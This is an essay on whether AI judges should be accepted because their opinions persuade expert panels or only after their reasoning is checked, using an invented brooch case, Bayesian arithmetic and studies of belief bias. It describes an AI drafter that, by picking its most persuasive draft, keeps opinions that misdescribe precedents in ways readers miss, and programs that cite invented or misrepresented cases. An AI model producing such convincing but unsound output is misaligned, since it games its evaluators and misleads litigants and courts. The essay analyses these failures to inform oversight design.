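# Accepting AI judges and AI experts: convincing qualified readers or checking the reasoning

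## What it means for an opinion to convince, to be sound and to be checked

In automated adjudication, an AI system decides a legal dispute or writes the opinion that decides it. An opinion is the document in which a judge announces a decision and gives reasons for it. Expert witnesses also write opinions, on questions of medicine, engineering or accounting, and courts rely on them. AI systems can now draft both kinds. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes generative AI that reads both sides' papers, analyzes the legal issues and drafts a ruling. Ehrlich thinks its pull on overburdened courts is "likely irresistible". If retired judges and law professors read such drafts and find them convincing, that may be reason enough to let the system decide, or someone may still need to check its reasoning in another way.

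The choice matters because a convincing opinion can be wrong. The following invented opinion, set in England, reads well but has a flaw.

> Ms Reed lost a gold brooch in a public park in 2014. Mr Cole found it, asked around without success, and in 2015 sold it to Ms Dunn, who bought it honestly. Ms Reed recognized it in 2024 and now sues for its return. I sympathize with her, but the law has been clear for three centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722) a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel, and the Court of King's Bench held that a finder acquires a title good against all the world. Mr Cole acquired that title as a finder, and it passed to Ms Dunn when she paid for the brooch. I dismiss the claim.

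The case, court, year and boy are all real, but the court held that a finder may keep a jewel against everyone *except the rightful owner*. The boy was suing a goldsmith whose apprentice had pocketed the stones, and the owner never appeared. Ms Reed is the owner, so the precedent does not support a finder's claim against her.

An opinion is convincing if qualified readers, meaning people with the training to assess it, accept it once they have read it. Whether it convinces therefore depends partly on the readers and can change from one panel to the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The brooch opinion is valid, because if finders did get a title good against all the world, and if a sale passes that title on, Ms Dunn would have to win. A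 sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so the brooch opinion is not sound, because at least one of its premises is false. Judges also reason by analogy and weigh testimony, so a legal opinion is sound in a slightly wider sense if its premises are true or legally correct and properly support its conclusion.

The right party still won. Under the *Limitation Act 1980*, an owner has six years to sue for conversion, which means dealing with someone else's goods as one's own. If the owner hasn't recovered the goods by then, the owner's title ends. The six years began no later than the sale in 2015, so Ms Reed's title had ended by 2021. (If Mr Cole had stolen the brooch, the Act would lift the time limit against him, but an honest purchase would still start the six years for Ms Dunn.) The opinion therefore reaches the right result, but the reason it is right appears nowhere in it.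 If Ms Reed had sued in 2019, the same paragraph would have been just as convincing, and she would have lost a brooch she still owned. A later judge who relied on its phrase "good against all the world" would wrong the next owner in the same way.

### Two standards

Under the persuasion standard, an AI's opinions are acceptable if qualified readers find them at least as convincing as those of the humans it would replace. The standard comes from Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Volokh would in principle accept any software as a judge if its opinions regularly beat those of human judges in blind writing contests (the "Henry Test") and its operators can protect it from hacking. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he found it hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

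Under the verification standard, an AI's opinions are acceptable only if they pass a check that does not depend on how convincing they are. The check may examine the premises and steps of an opinion, much as a proof checker program tests each step of a formal proof. Or it may score the AI on questions with independently established answers.

Courts already apply a small version of this to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The brooch opinion would meet the first requirement but fail the second, which is much harder to enforce. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes several kinds of bad citation, including cases that do not exist, citations that lead to a different case from the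 one named, wrong page numbers and altered quotations, and notes that each needs its own method of checking. *Legal Hallucination* planted such errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI checkers could find them. The best system reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched names. It struggled with page numbers, misquotations and real cases whose content the brief misrepresented, which is the flaw in the brooch opinion.

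### Settled questions and hard cases

An opinion can be scored only against a right answer, and the law supplies one only some of the time. Competent English lawyers agree that an owner has six years to sue over a converted brooch. But able lawyers have long disagreed about whether a constitutional ban on cruel punishments forbids the death penalty, and there are precedents on each side. A question like this is a hard case, meaning that competent lawyers disagree about it and there is no agreed answer to score against.

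Both standards have limits in hard cases. A checker can still confirm that the precedents exist and hold what the opinion attributes to them, that the facts are in the record, and that the steps follow. But two opinions with opposite conclusions might both pass, and then checking gives no basis for choosing between them. Readers can say which opinion they find more convincing, but nobody can measure how often they are right. A defender of the persuasion standard can reply that nobody asks more of a human judge in a hard case than a well-argued decision within the range that experts would accept.

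That reply seems fair, but it does not help with the brooch, where the law had an answer and the opinion misstated it. Also, an opinion on a hard question usually depends on many settled ones, such as what a statute provides, what an earlier court held or what a witness testified, and an error in any of them can lead to the wrong answer on the hard question.

### When acceptance is evidence

Being convinced is often a perfectly good sign that an argument is sound. How good depends on two rates: how often readers accept sound opinions, and how often they accept unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them with the share of opinions that were sound to begin with:

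P(sound | accepted) = P(accepted | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(accepted)

If 800 of 1,000 opinions are sound, and readers accept 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, they accept 720 sound opinions and 60 unsound ones. About 92% of the accepted opinions (720 of 780) are then sound, compared with 80% of all the opinions. The next case changes only how often readers spot unsound opinions.

| Unsound opinions that readers accept | Accepted and sound | Accepted and unsound | Chance that an accepted opinion is sound |
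|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| 80% | 720 | 160 | 82% |
| 90% | 720 | 180 | 80% |

How much readers' acceptance raises the probability that an opinion is sound depends on the ratio of the rates at which they accept sound and unsound opinions. In the top row that ratio is three to one, so acceptance raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. In the bottom row the two rates are equal, so the probability stays at the starting 80%.

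The same decline can happen without readers getting worse, if a more skillful writer makes unsound opinions as attractive as sound ones. A contest judged on acceptance would reward this. The writer in the top row convinces readers 78% of the time and the writer in the bottom row 90% of the time, though both produce the same number of sound opinions. The second writer would still score 90% if only 70% of their opinions were sound.

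Adding readers helps if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three such readers each accept opinions at the rates in the top row. An opinion that all three accept then has about a 99% probability of being sound. With the rates in the middle row, the probability is only 85%. If the readers all miss the same errors, the second and third readers add very little.

### Why trained readers miss flaws

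A fallacy, in the working definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, is an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". Some fallacies have an invalid form that a logician can identify. Others depend on wording, as when "notice" means a formal letter in one premise and mere awareness in the next. Appeals to authority are fallacious when the authority is not a relevant one. Lawyers properly argue by citing authority, so a citation in an opinion is not suspicious in itself, but the reader has to open the cited case to find out whether it supports the point.

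Readers often do not look that hard, partly because of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates four short passages each, written like newspaper articles. The students were told to assume that everything in a passage was true and judge whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Half the arguments were valid. Swapping two terms turned a believable conclusion ("some addictive things are not cigarettes") into an unbelievable one ("some cigarettes are not addictive") without changing the logical form, and 32 other people rated the conclusions to confirm the difference. The students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, compared with 46% of the valid and 8% of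 the invalid arguments when it was unbelievable.

The students' acceptance was good evidence that an argument was valid when they disbelieved its conclusion, because they then accepted valid arguments nearly six times as often as invalid ones, but it was no evidence when they believed the conclusion. The sample was small, and the task tested only validity, not whether the premises were true. Still, the brooch opinion concludes that an honest buyer keeps a brooch after nine years, which seems reasonable and is also the law, and a conclusion like that would lead readers to accept the opinion without checking its reasoning.

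Training in logic was not enough by itself to make people reject an invalid argument with a true conclusion. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019) tested 80 students who had just sat the exam for a 64-hour logic course and 50 who had taken no such course. The argument was that all flowers fade, all roses fade, and so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow. Asked whether it "follows from the premises", 10% of the trained students and 4% of the untrained rejected the argument. When new groups were asked whether the conclusion *necessarily* follows from the given premises, 77% of the trained students and 66% of the untrained rejected it. Macchi and colleagues conclude that people mostly had the ability to judge the argument but had misunderstood what they were being asked to do. If so, the instructions to a panel matter a great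 deal, because readers who are not asked to look for a flaw may well not look for one.

On contested subjects, readers also disagree about which conclusions are believable. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 1,489 volunteers a short lesson in logic and then asked each to judge four political arguments. The volunteers judged 53% of the arguments correctly. Across the paper's three studies, liberals were better at finding the flaws in arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives in arguments for liberal ones. A panel of mixed views might therefore catch more flaws than a panel that agrees.

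There is less evidence on lawyers, and it is mixed. The Open University's *Empirical evidence* describes a 1999 study by Redding and Reppucci, in which American judges' and law students' views on the death penalty influenced whether they would admit research about it as evidence. However, *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 controls and found that gruesome descriptions of a harm swayed the legal professionals less. Legal experience does seem to make people less susceptible to some distractions, but neither study tested whether a judge notices a misdescribed precedent.

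### How a model writes an opinion, and how courts check judges

A large language model drafts a legal opinion one word fragment at a time. It uses the briefs, its instructions and the draft so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process thousands of times. Developers have tuned the model on enormous quantities of writing, then trained it further toward answers that score well. Nothing in these basic steps tests whether a sentence is true, though many systems also produce working notes before the draft and search legal databases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* explains that the model produces a citation where one is likely to come next, often formatted better than a junior lawyer's, and the case may not exist. Database search reduces such inventions, but it is less effective at preventing the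 model from attributing the wrong holding to a real case. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) thinks that citing a source that does not support the claim may be the more pernicious error.

Human judges make mistakes too, and courts have ways of finding them. In common-law countries, a judge who decides a contested point of law ordinarily gives written reasons, so the parties can see what the decision rests on. The loser can usually appeal. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they tend to defer to the trial judge on the facts because they did not see the witnesses. They generally sit in panels, and a judge who is not persuaded by the majority can publish a dissent, where later courts can read the argument against the ruling.

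All of this works through readers, so human judging already depends partly on persuasion. But readers' motives differ. Ms Reed's barrister has a client who has just lost a brooch, and so has good reason to open the report of *Armory* and find the words about the rightful owner. A professor comparing two opinions for quality has much less reason to do so. The system still has large gaps, because appeals cost money, many losing parties never bring one, and no higher court corrects the highest. Yet appeals do catch errors of this kind. The scholar Damien Charlotin's database of AI-related court errors, which had 1,522 cases by late May 2026, includes *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which a California appeals court reversed the judgment. The entry records an invented case and a misrepresented legal rule, and it lists both a lawyer and a judge under "Party Using AI".

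## Volokh's proposal to accept AI judges whose opinions persuade retired judges

Volokh was a law professor at UCLA when he published *Chief Justice Robots* in 2019. No program could then write a usable legal brief, and he offered the article as a thought experiment about software that might never exist. Ehrlich's account of AI-drafted rulings shows that part of that software now exists. The remaining, more contentious part is Volokh's claim that a program able to write persuasive legal drafts needs only small additions before it can decide the case itself.

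### Judging the product against average work

Volokh thinks all skilled work should be judged by the product, regardless of how the worker made it. By this rule, a hospital should use a program that diagnoses illness reliably, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. He would require an AI judge to explain its rulings in writing, because he thinks a machine's rulings would not be credible without explanations. He accepts that an explanation might not describe how the AI actually reached its ruling.

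Volokh imagines two machines to show how far he would take this. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law, with instructions for reconciling them when they conflict. Judge Robby might generate millions of opinions and screen them with an algorithm that compares each one with the binding precedents. Robby does nothing that a lawyer would recognize as following rules. If expert readers still find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would prefer Robby. He would likewise accept a sentencing program that feels nothing if readers who don't know which sentences are the program's find them wiser and more compassionate than a human judge's.

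The Henry Test, which settles such comparisons, is named after John Henry, the steel-driver of American folk song who raced a steam drill. About ten average performers in some field and one program each carry out about ten tasks. If the results can't be measured objectively, a panel of about ten experts grades them without knowing who produced which. For legal briefs, Volokh suggests hiring ten lawyers to write ten briefs each and ten retired judges to say which briefs persuade them most. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, though cautious organizers could require more than a bare majority of the panel.

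He calls this pass mark the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion", a schlub being an unimpressive person. He considers John Henry's victory practically pointless because the railroad could never have hired a whole crew of John Henrys and only needed a drill that beat the crews it had. The relevant average depends on the job, so a program for a supreme court would compete with experienced appellate judges. Volokh adds that a 10% error rate in courtroom interpreting is worse if the errors reverse what a witness said than if they are trivial. That seems right for judges too, but a panel voting for the more persuasive text can weigh only the errors it notices.

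### From drafter to judge

Volokh would give the program authority in stages, starting with uncontroversial work such as interpreting for witnesses and writing briefs for clients. Then it would draft opinions for a judge who had already chosen the result, and later recommend the result as well. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts and its opinions passed a Henry Test, Volokh would let it decide cases.

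He compares this to a law firm, where partners revise an associate's briefs until they trust the associate enough to offer a partnership. The firm moves from "retail" evaluation of each brief to a single "wholesale" evaluation of the person. Businesses could agree by contract to use AI arbitrators long before any court required litigants to accept an AI judge. In the United States, full AI judges would mostly need constitutional amendments, and Volokh would allow a human council to decide the few most divisive constitutional questions.

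Promoting the AI to judge removes the person who has been reading each draft. Any type of error that the evaluation missed then enters judgments, and only the parties and the appeal courts are left to find it.

### The rule for choosing a result

Unlike a lawyer writing a brief, a judge has to choose a side. Volokh first suggests that the program write an opinion for each possible outcome, and that a human judge read them all and adopt the most persuasive. In his second version, the program scores its own opinions and picks the highest-scoring one, since a program that can write persuasively can presumably also estimate how persuasive a text will be.

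He puts the rule in symbols in a footnote. Let R be the set of results open to the court, M(r) the most persuasive opinion that anyone could write for the result r, and P(o) the persuasiveness of an opinion o to a particular audience. The program chooses a result r* for which

P(M(r*)) ≥ P(M(r)) for every r in R

and issues M(r*) as its opinion. In the brooch case, R has two members: Ms Dunn returns the brooch, or she keeps it. The program writes the best opinion it can for each. If it estimates that 55% of retired judges would adopt the first and 70% the second, Ms Dunn keeps the brooch.

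The *Limitation Act* and *Armory v Delamirie* are not part of the rule and affect the outcome only through P, to the extent that the audience knows the law and looks for it. Misstating *Armory* lowers an opinion's score, and leads the program to drop it, only if retired judges would notice the error. The program also has to use an estimate of P, which Volokh calls a "likely persuasion meter". The Henry Test compares that estimate with the reactions of real readers, but does not compare those reactions with the law.

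The automated version also gives the judge less information, because it shows only the winning side's case, while the first version shows the best case for each side. The opinion can sound exactly as confident when the program scored the two sides 70 to 69 as when it scored them 70 to 20.

### Why persuasion, and why he does not fear manipulation

Volokh avoids correctness as a criterion because people disagree about what is correct and a single reader often finds several answers defensible. Legal realists, who hold that legal rules often leave judges free to decide either way, doubt that there is always a right answer. An evaluator doesn't have to settle that dispute, because each member of the panel only reports whether the opinion persuaded them, by whatever idea of correctness they hold.

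He also thinks courts already work this way. The side that persuades the judge wins the lawsuit, and judges write to persuade the parties, their colleagues and the court above. Trial judges in Pennsylvania even end some opinions by telling the appeal court that it should affirm. Justice Elena Kagan described her move from arguing the government's cases to sitting on the Supreme Court as a change from persuading nine people to persuading eight.

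Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive only if the reader agrees with it. Lawyers often call an argument persuasive without accepting it, and he does not count that. The reader does not have to disagree at first, so an opinion that a judge agrees with immediately counts as much as one that takes fifty pages to convince the judge.

One worry is that a program built to persuade will manipulate its readers. Volokh quotes Cicero's warning about eloquence without wisdom and replies that the panel consists of retired judges, who have spent decades resisting trained persuaders. He expects them to be "pretty good" at recognizing arguments that make legal sense and discarding improper appeals to emotion. He asks what more anyone can reasonably demand of the drafter if such people accept an opinion's reasoning.

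Volokh gives no data for this, and one of his footnotes cites contrary evidence. A 2015 study by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found that judges' emotional reactions to litigants often materially influence their decisions, even where the legal rules would not allow it. In court, a judge who sees through a slick brief has usually just read the other side's answer to it. Readers in a Henry Test get the opinion without an opponent's reply, so their experience may help them less than Volokh assumes. It probably does protect them against crude appeals to sympathy, but a smooth misdescription of a precedent is harder to resist because it contains no emotional appeal for them to notice.

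### A different test for facts

Judges also have to decide what happened, and Volokh would test this skill by accuracy rather than persuasion. He would give the program and several experienced human judges the same test cases, with recordings of testimony, documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses lie, some tell the truth and some are mistaken. The organizers know the truth in each case, perhaps because decisive evidence surfaced later or because they have held some evidence back. The program passes if it finds the truth at least as often as the humans do. It may also have to explain its findings, but mainly so that the public will believe them.

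Volokh acknowledges that cases with a definite answer are not typical, since many real disputes never get one. But he asks why, if a program matches human judges wherever its answers can be checked, we should trust it less than them in the remaining cases.

Volokh's argument about facts is a good one, and it applies to law as well. The time limit in the brooch case is settled, and anyone can look up what the Court of King's Bench held in 1722. An examiner could score the program and human judges on a hundred problems of settled law. If the program did well on those, it would deserve some trust on questions without settled answers, just as Volokh argues for facts. He gives up on correctness because lawyers disagree about it, but that reason covers only hard cases. He never explains why settled legal questions should get the weaker test too.

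### What a persuaded panel shows

If the panel finds an opinion persuasive, Volokh writes, "that means they have concluded the result is correct". On his definition of persuasion this is true, but what the panel has concluded and what is correct are different things. The argument needs two steps:

1. The opinion persuaded the panel, so the panel believes that the result is correct.
2. The panel believes that the result is correct, so it probably is.

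The first step holds by definition. The second depends on how often readers like these accept unsound opinions of this kind, the rate that determined the result in the earlier example of 1,000 opinions. A Henry Test does not measure this rate, because it counts acceptances whether or not the opinions are sound.

Volokh puts his point in the first person, which hides the gap between persuading people and judging well. He asks how he could sensibly tell a judge who keeps persuading him that the judge is bad at judging. That would be odd to say, but only because it is in the first person and the present tense. Nobody can comfortably say "this is correct, and I don't believe it", which philosophers call Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. People can easily say that someone else believed something and was wrong, or that they believed it themselves last year and were wrong. Litigants are not on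 the panel, so they can say that it was persuaded and was wrong.

The gap also exists on hard questions. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), six Supreme Court justices upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Court said that *Korematsu* had been wrong the day it was decided. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by Axios when Volokh was presenting his article, said that an algorithm could also have produced *Korematsu*, but would not have known decades later that it had misjudged. Volokh would address the second point by rerunning the contest every three years or so with newer programs. But a panel of qualified readers in 1944 might well have approved the opinion.

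Volokh concedes in one place that an opinion could persuade the panel without being right. Judges who develop the law must predict how people will react to a new rule, and lawyers are not very good at such predictions, so a program could win the contest merely because its forecasts matched the panel's mistakes. He still calls the test the best measure available, "whether or not it's a great measure". The same problem seems to arise wherever readers make systematic errors, such as not opening the cases that an opinion cites.

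Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, attacks the proposal more directly, with two objections. For the weaker one, he uses a stock example from legal philosophy, a rule against vehicles in a park, and imagines a father ticketed for pushing a baby stroller. A reader who is sure the father should win reads a brilliant opinion against him, and still sides with him but now thinks the case is close. Hasday says the opinion was persuasive even though the reader still considers it wrong. But by Volokh's definition the opinion failed to persuade, because the reader never agreed with it. A better counterexample would be an opinion that fully convinces the reader but is wrong.

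Hasday also objects that Americans have rarely agreed on who the experts are, as the history of "blue ribbon" commissions shows. Volokh partly accepts this. He expects liberals and conservatives to prefer different programs, and suggests that elected politicians, or experts whom voters choose, could serve as evaluators for the highest courts. That may be the honest solution for questions that depend on political values. It makes less sense for a question such as whether a limitation period is six years, because the answer doesn't depend on who chooses the evaluators.

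### Searching for the most persuasive text

The selection rule worsens the panel's mistakes, which have so far been treated as fixed and the same for every writer. This is because M(r) is by definition the most persuasive opinion available, and a program can search for it through far more drafts than any law clerk could write.

Suppose that the law clearly favors one side, so that every honest draft for the other side has a flaw that a retired judge would notice. Suppose also that one in a hundred drafts for the weaker side hides the flaw by misdescribing a precedent, and does it so well that judges miss it and prefer that draft to anything written for the stronger side. A program that writes a single opinion for the weaker side has a 1% chance of producing such a draft. If it writes 100 and keeps the one that scores highest, the chance that at least one is of this kind is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or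 about 63%. With 500 drafts, the chance is over 99%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the program simply keeps the highest-scoring draft, which in this example is one that misdescribes a precedent.

The numbers are invented. The search also makes visible mistakes rarer, because drafts with flaws that judges can see score badly and the program discards them. The total number of errors might even fall. But the remaining errors are the ones this audience cannot see, and a fresh panel of similar people would miss them too.

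Human advocates select their arguments in the same way, and so do judges who want to avoid reversal, but they try fewer versions and might hesitate to misstate a case they have read. A program could have a safeguard in place of that hesitation. Volokh's imaginary Judge Robby compares every candidate opinion with the binding precedents before choosing one, which is the kind of check that would catch the misdescription. But this check is optional. A program without it would pass the Henry Test just as easily if the retired judges could not see its errors, and might do better because it would have a larger number of persuasive opinions to choose from.

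### Ten opinions are a small sample

Even a flaw that every reader would spot can go undetected in a short contest, because it may not appear in any of the test opinions. If 5% of a program's opinions contain the flaw, and the ten test cases are a random sample, the chance that none of the ten opinions contains it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Share of opinions with the flaw | Chance that 10 opinions include none | Chance that 100 opinions include none | Opinions needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
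|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | almost zero | 29 |

These figures assume that readers always notice the flaw when they meet it. If they notice it half the time, the number of opinions needed in the middle row rises from 59 to 119. If they never notice it, no number of opinions is enough. Adding readers doesn't help with the sampling either, because they all read the same ten opinions.

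A comparison with humans can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the program makes some serious mistake in 5% of its opinions and the human contestants make it in 2% of theirs. If the program writes 10 opinions and ten humans write 10 each, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 human opinions contains the mistake. In about 52% of such contests, the mistake would appear in at least one human opinion and in none of the program's. The panel could then reasonably conclude that the program is more careful, though it makes the mistake two and a half times as often.

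Volokh gives "ten" only as an example, and a larger contest would be affordable because one test can serve every court that might use the program. His plan for promotion helps even more, because human judges would have reviewed the program's drafts in ordinary cases for some time before it decided anything, which could mean thousands of opinions. That largely solves the sampling problem for flaws that a reviewing judge can see. It does little about flaws the judge can't see, since a judge who adopts a draft without noticing the error adds to the program's good record.

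Volokh points out that one program might handle all the cases in a jurisdiction, so a flaw that affects 5% of 100,000 rulings would produce 5,000 bad ones. Litigants may also learn what triggers the flaw. If they can run the program themselves, he notes, they could submit thousands of versions of the same facts to find wording that wins for no good legal reason. The flaw would then appear far more often in real cases than in any random sample. Volokh thinks it unlikely that some set of magic words would make a human judge rule automatically for a litigant, though lawyers exploit human judges' weaknesses too. For disputed facts, he suggests having several independently designed programs vote, which would help to the extent that they err in different cases.

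### Cheap persuasion

The Henry Test rests on the assumption that an opinion's persuasiveness is evidence about the decision behind it. Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that AI weakens this connection. He assumes that effective writing tools will be cheap and widespread, and that even the best will fall well short of mind control, but he worries about what happens when everyone can write well.

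Writing an opinion is now partly a test of the decision. Judges sometimes start drafting, find that the opinion "will not write", and change their minds. The California judge Roger Traynor called putting a decision into writing "thinking at its hardest". A writing tool makes it easy to produce a plausible opinion for a weak position, so judges will abandon fewer bad decisions while drafting. Re accepts that a judge could also use the tool to find counterarguments before deciding, and would then decide better. But he suspects that judges will often decide quickly and have the tool supply the reasons, because that is easier.

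If writing a good opinion for a bad result takes weeks of skilled labor and often fails, a good opinion is some evidence that its result is right. It is much weaker evidence if a program can write one for either side in a minute. Re thinks legal systems have always relied on persuasive argument being scarce, because that scarcity makes it expensive to litigate against clear law. With AI, the losing side of an easy case could produce arguments sophisticated enough to make the case look hard.

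Re considers several ways that readers might respond. In the most hopeful, both parties have equally good tools, the best argument on each side comes out, and the stronger one becomes obvious. In another, each political camp gets opinions tailored to its own prejudices and grows more certain. In a third, there is so much persuasive reasoning that, Re writes, "there might as well be none at all", and readers stop trusting legal reasoning and judge a ruling by who wrote it, which interest groups applaud it and what its consequences will be.

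The last two possibilities would each damage the Henry Test. If readers keep responding to good prose as they always have, a program can persuade them without deciding well. If they learn to discount good prose, they lose the reactions that the contest was supposed to measure, and programs that decide well would score about the same as programs that decide badly. Re presents all this as speculation and does not estimate how likely it is. The claim about cost seems solid, though, since the tools already exist. It is much less certain how well experienced judges will learn to separate the argument from the polish.

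Re suggests a rule that would repair part of Volokh's design: an independently validated AI tool must write a dissent to every judicial opinion, to be circulated before the court decides. Volokh's program already writes the best opinion for the losing side before it picks a winner, so publishing that opinion would take almost no extra work. Readers would at least see the opposing argument. That might not be enough, because if both opinions contain errors that readers miss, comparing them doesn't show which to believe.

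### How else to choose a judge

The best reply to these objections is that human judges face no comparable test, in which a blind panel would grade their opinions in ten cases. Presidents, governors and voters choose American judges on reputation, ideology and credentials, and Volokh considers credentials a weak guide to quality. He suspects that formal testing would improve the selection of human judges too, but that convention, and perhaps the dignity of people well into their careers, prevents it. "We have to choose judges somehow," he writes, and without an objective measure the best anyone can do is pick evaluators they trust and see who persuades them. Anyone who rejects the Henry Test because panels make mistakes should be at least as troubled by how human judges are chosen now.

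Some tribunals do examine their members. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, answer 50 multiple-choice questions, write a judgment on a set of facts in two hours and then sit an interview. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three language models on the two written parts. All three did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions but failed the written judgment, which a human committee marked. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would score. The exam's design is more interesting, because it tests candidates both on questions with known answers and on whether their writing satisfies human readers, and a candidate can do well on one and badly on the other. Karp and colleagues also had AI systems grade the judgments, and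 their marks often differed from the committee's. That is a reason for caution about Volokh's second version, which relies on a program to predict what experts will accept.

Critics still need an alternative to the panel in hard cases, and Hasday proposes agreement with higher courts. A court system would randomly assign cases to human and AI trial judges and compare how often the appeal court reversed each group. The test would cover only rulings made on paper, such as those on motions to dismiss a claim before trial. Since the system already treats the higher court's answer as the right one, nobody has to settle what correctness means.

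The plan is workable and uses decisions with real consequences, but it depends more on persuasion than it appears to. Appeal judges read the opinion under appeal, so if an AI judge writes more persuasively than human judges, appeal courts may reverse it less often for that reason alone. To avoid this, appeal judges would have to decide without seeing that opinion, which is not how appeals work.

A program could also match a higher court's decisions just by knowing how its members usually vote. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four leading models predict the outcome of every case argued before the Supreme Court in its 2025 term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of the models' success with individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological divisions rather than analysis of the case.

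Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, bases the case for AI judges on predictability instead. He imagines a country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. People could also ask it for an advisory opinion before they act. Predictability is easy to measure, and it is worth having because people can plan around a rule they know. But it doesn't show that a judge's rulings are correct, since a judge that misreads a statute the same way every time is also perfectly predictable.

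None of these clearly beats a trusted panel on a question that divides competent lawyers, so Volokh's position is fairly strong on such questions. He also has a better idea than the Henry Test in the same article. To win acceptance for AI arbitrators, he suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree in advance on test cases and the correct result for each, or a range of acceptable results where they cannot settle on one. The arbitrator earns both groups' approval if its rulings match. Opponents who stand to lose from each other's errors would write the answers before seeing any opinion, so the program's prose could not influence them. A range also suits hard cases because it can exclude indefensible answers without implying that only one is right. Volokh admits that the two groups might not agree even on a range, in which case he would ask whether the program does at least as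 well as a human judge or jury.

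## Afrouzi's objection that a ruling needs the right reasons behind it

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a ruling is defective if the judge reached it on the wrong kind of grounds, even if the result is right and the opinion is word for word what a good human judge would have written. On this view, a program could match every answer that consumer and business groups had agreed on in advance and still be unfit to judge. Many other critics point to something AI does badly. Paar (2026), for example, argues that judging takes evaluative skills and an understanding of society that AI lacks, and a capable enough system might prove that wrong. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes perfect performance, so greater accuracy can't answer his objection.

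### The syntax monster

His thought experiment builds on one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by tracking particles, without using the idea of a broker or a share.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a creature, the syntax monster, that does the same with text. It has analyzed a vast body of writing and knows how regularly each pattern of characters follows others. From the papers the parties file, it can predict the exact opinion a human judge would have written. Suppose the people of its world replace their judges with it. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and its opinion contains all the usual legal reasons.

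Tom asks why he should pay. If the monster reported the actual basis of its ruling, it would tell him that certain characters tend to follow certain others in texts of this sort. That explains the ruling's wording but gives Tom no reason to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks he could fairly leave "with a chuckle". Tom could do the same if a human judge's only explanation was that judges are harsher before lunch.

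The monster could do some other jobs well. It could replace an economist who issues daily market forecasts, because the economist also relies on correlations. A newspaper could even print the monster's prediction of tomorrow's book review instead of the critic's own, since readers aren't entitled to the real reasons behind a review. But a court orders people to do things, so they can demand a justification.

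### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge must decide on grounds that are at least the right kind of thing to justify a ruling, such as a rule, a precedent or a value.
2. The real grounds of an AI system's output are correlations in its data.
3. A correlation can explain or predict a ruling, but it cannot answer the question of what someone ought to do.
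4. So an AI system's ruling lacks the grounds that a ruling needs, whatever its result and whatever reasons its opinion gives.

The first premise sets a very low standard. The grounds don't have to justify the ruling, and a judge who applies a rule mechanically meets the standard. In a footnote, Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that even a tyrant's whim meets it, because it is an answer to Tom's question, even if a bad one. He thinks most legal systems already impose this standard, and points out that appeal courts often send cases back because the reasoning was wrong. He doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to understand what it writes.

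Afrouzi best explains why grounds matter when he discusses hard cases. In such cases, often no outcome is clearly right in advance, and the eventual ruling is right partly because it came from a process that people can defend. A process that decides on reasons is easier to defend than one that decides on patterns of text characters. This seriously challenges the persuasion standard, because it applies to the very questions where a trusted panel seemed hard to improve on. The argument is much weaker in the brooch case, where Ms Reed's title ended after six years however the judge worked that out.

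Having a human check the program's rulings would not satisfy Afrouzi. A judge who considered each case afresh would make the program redundant, and an overworked judge would be tempted to approve whatever the program wrote. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes problems such as accuracy, which people can at least imagine solving, from the question of whether law made by AI can ever have the legitimacy of law made by humans.

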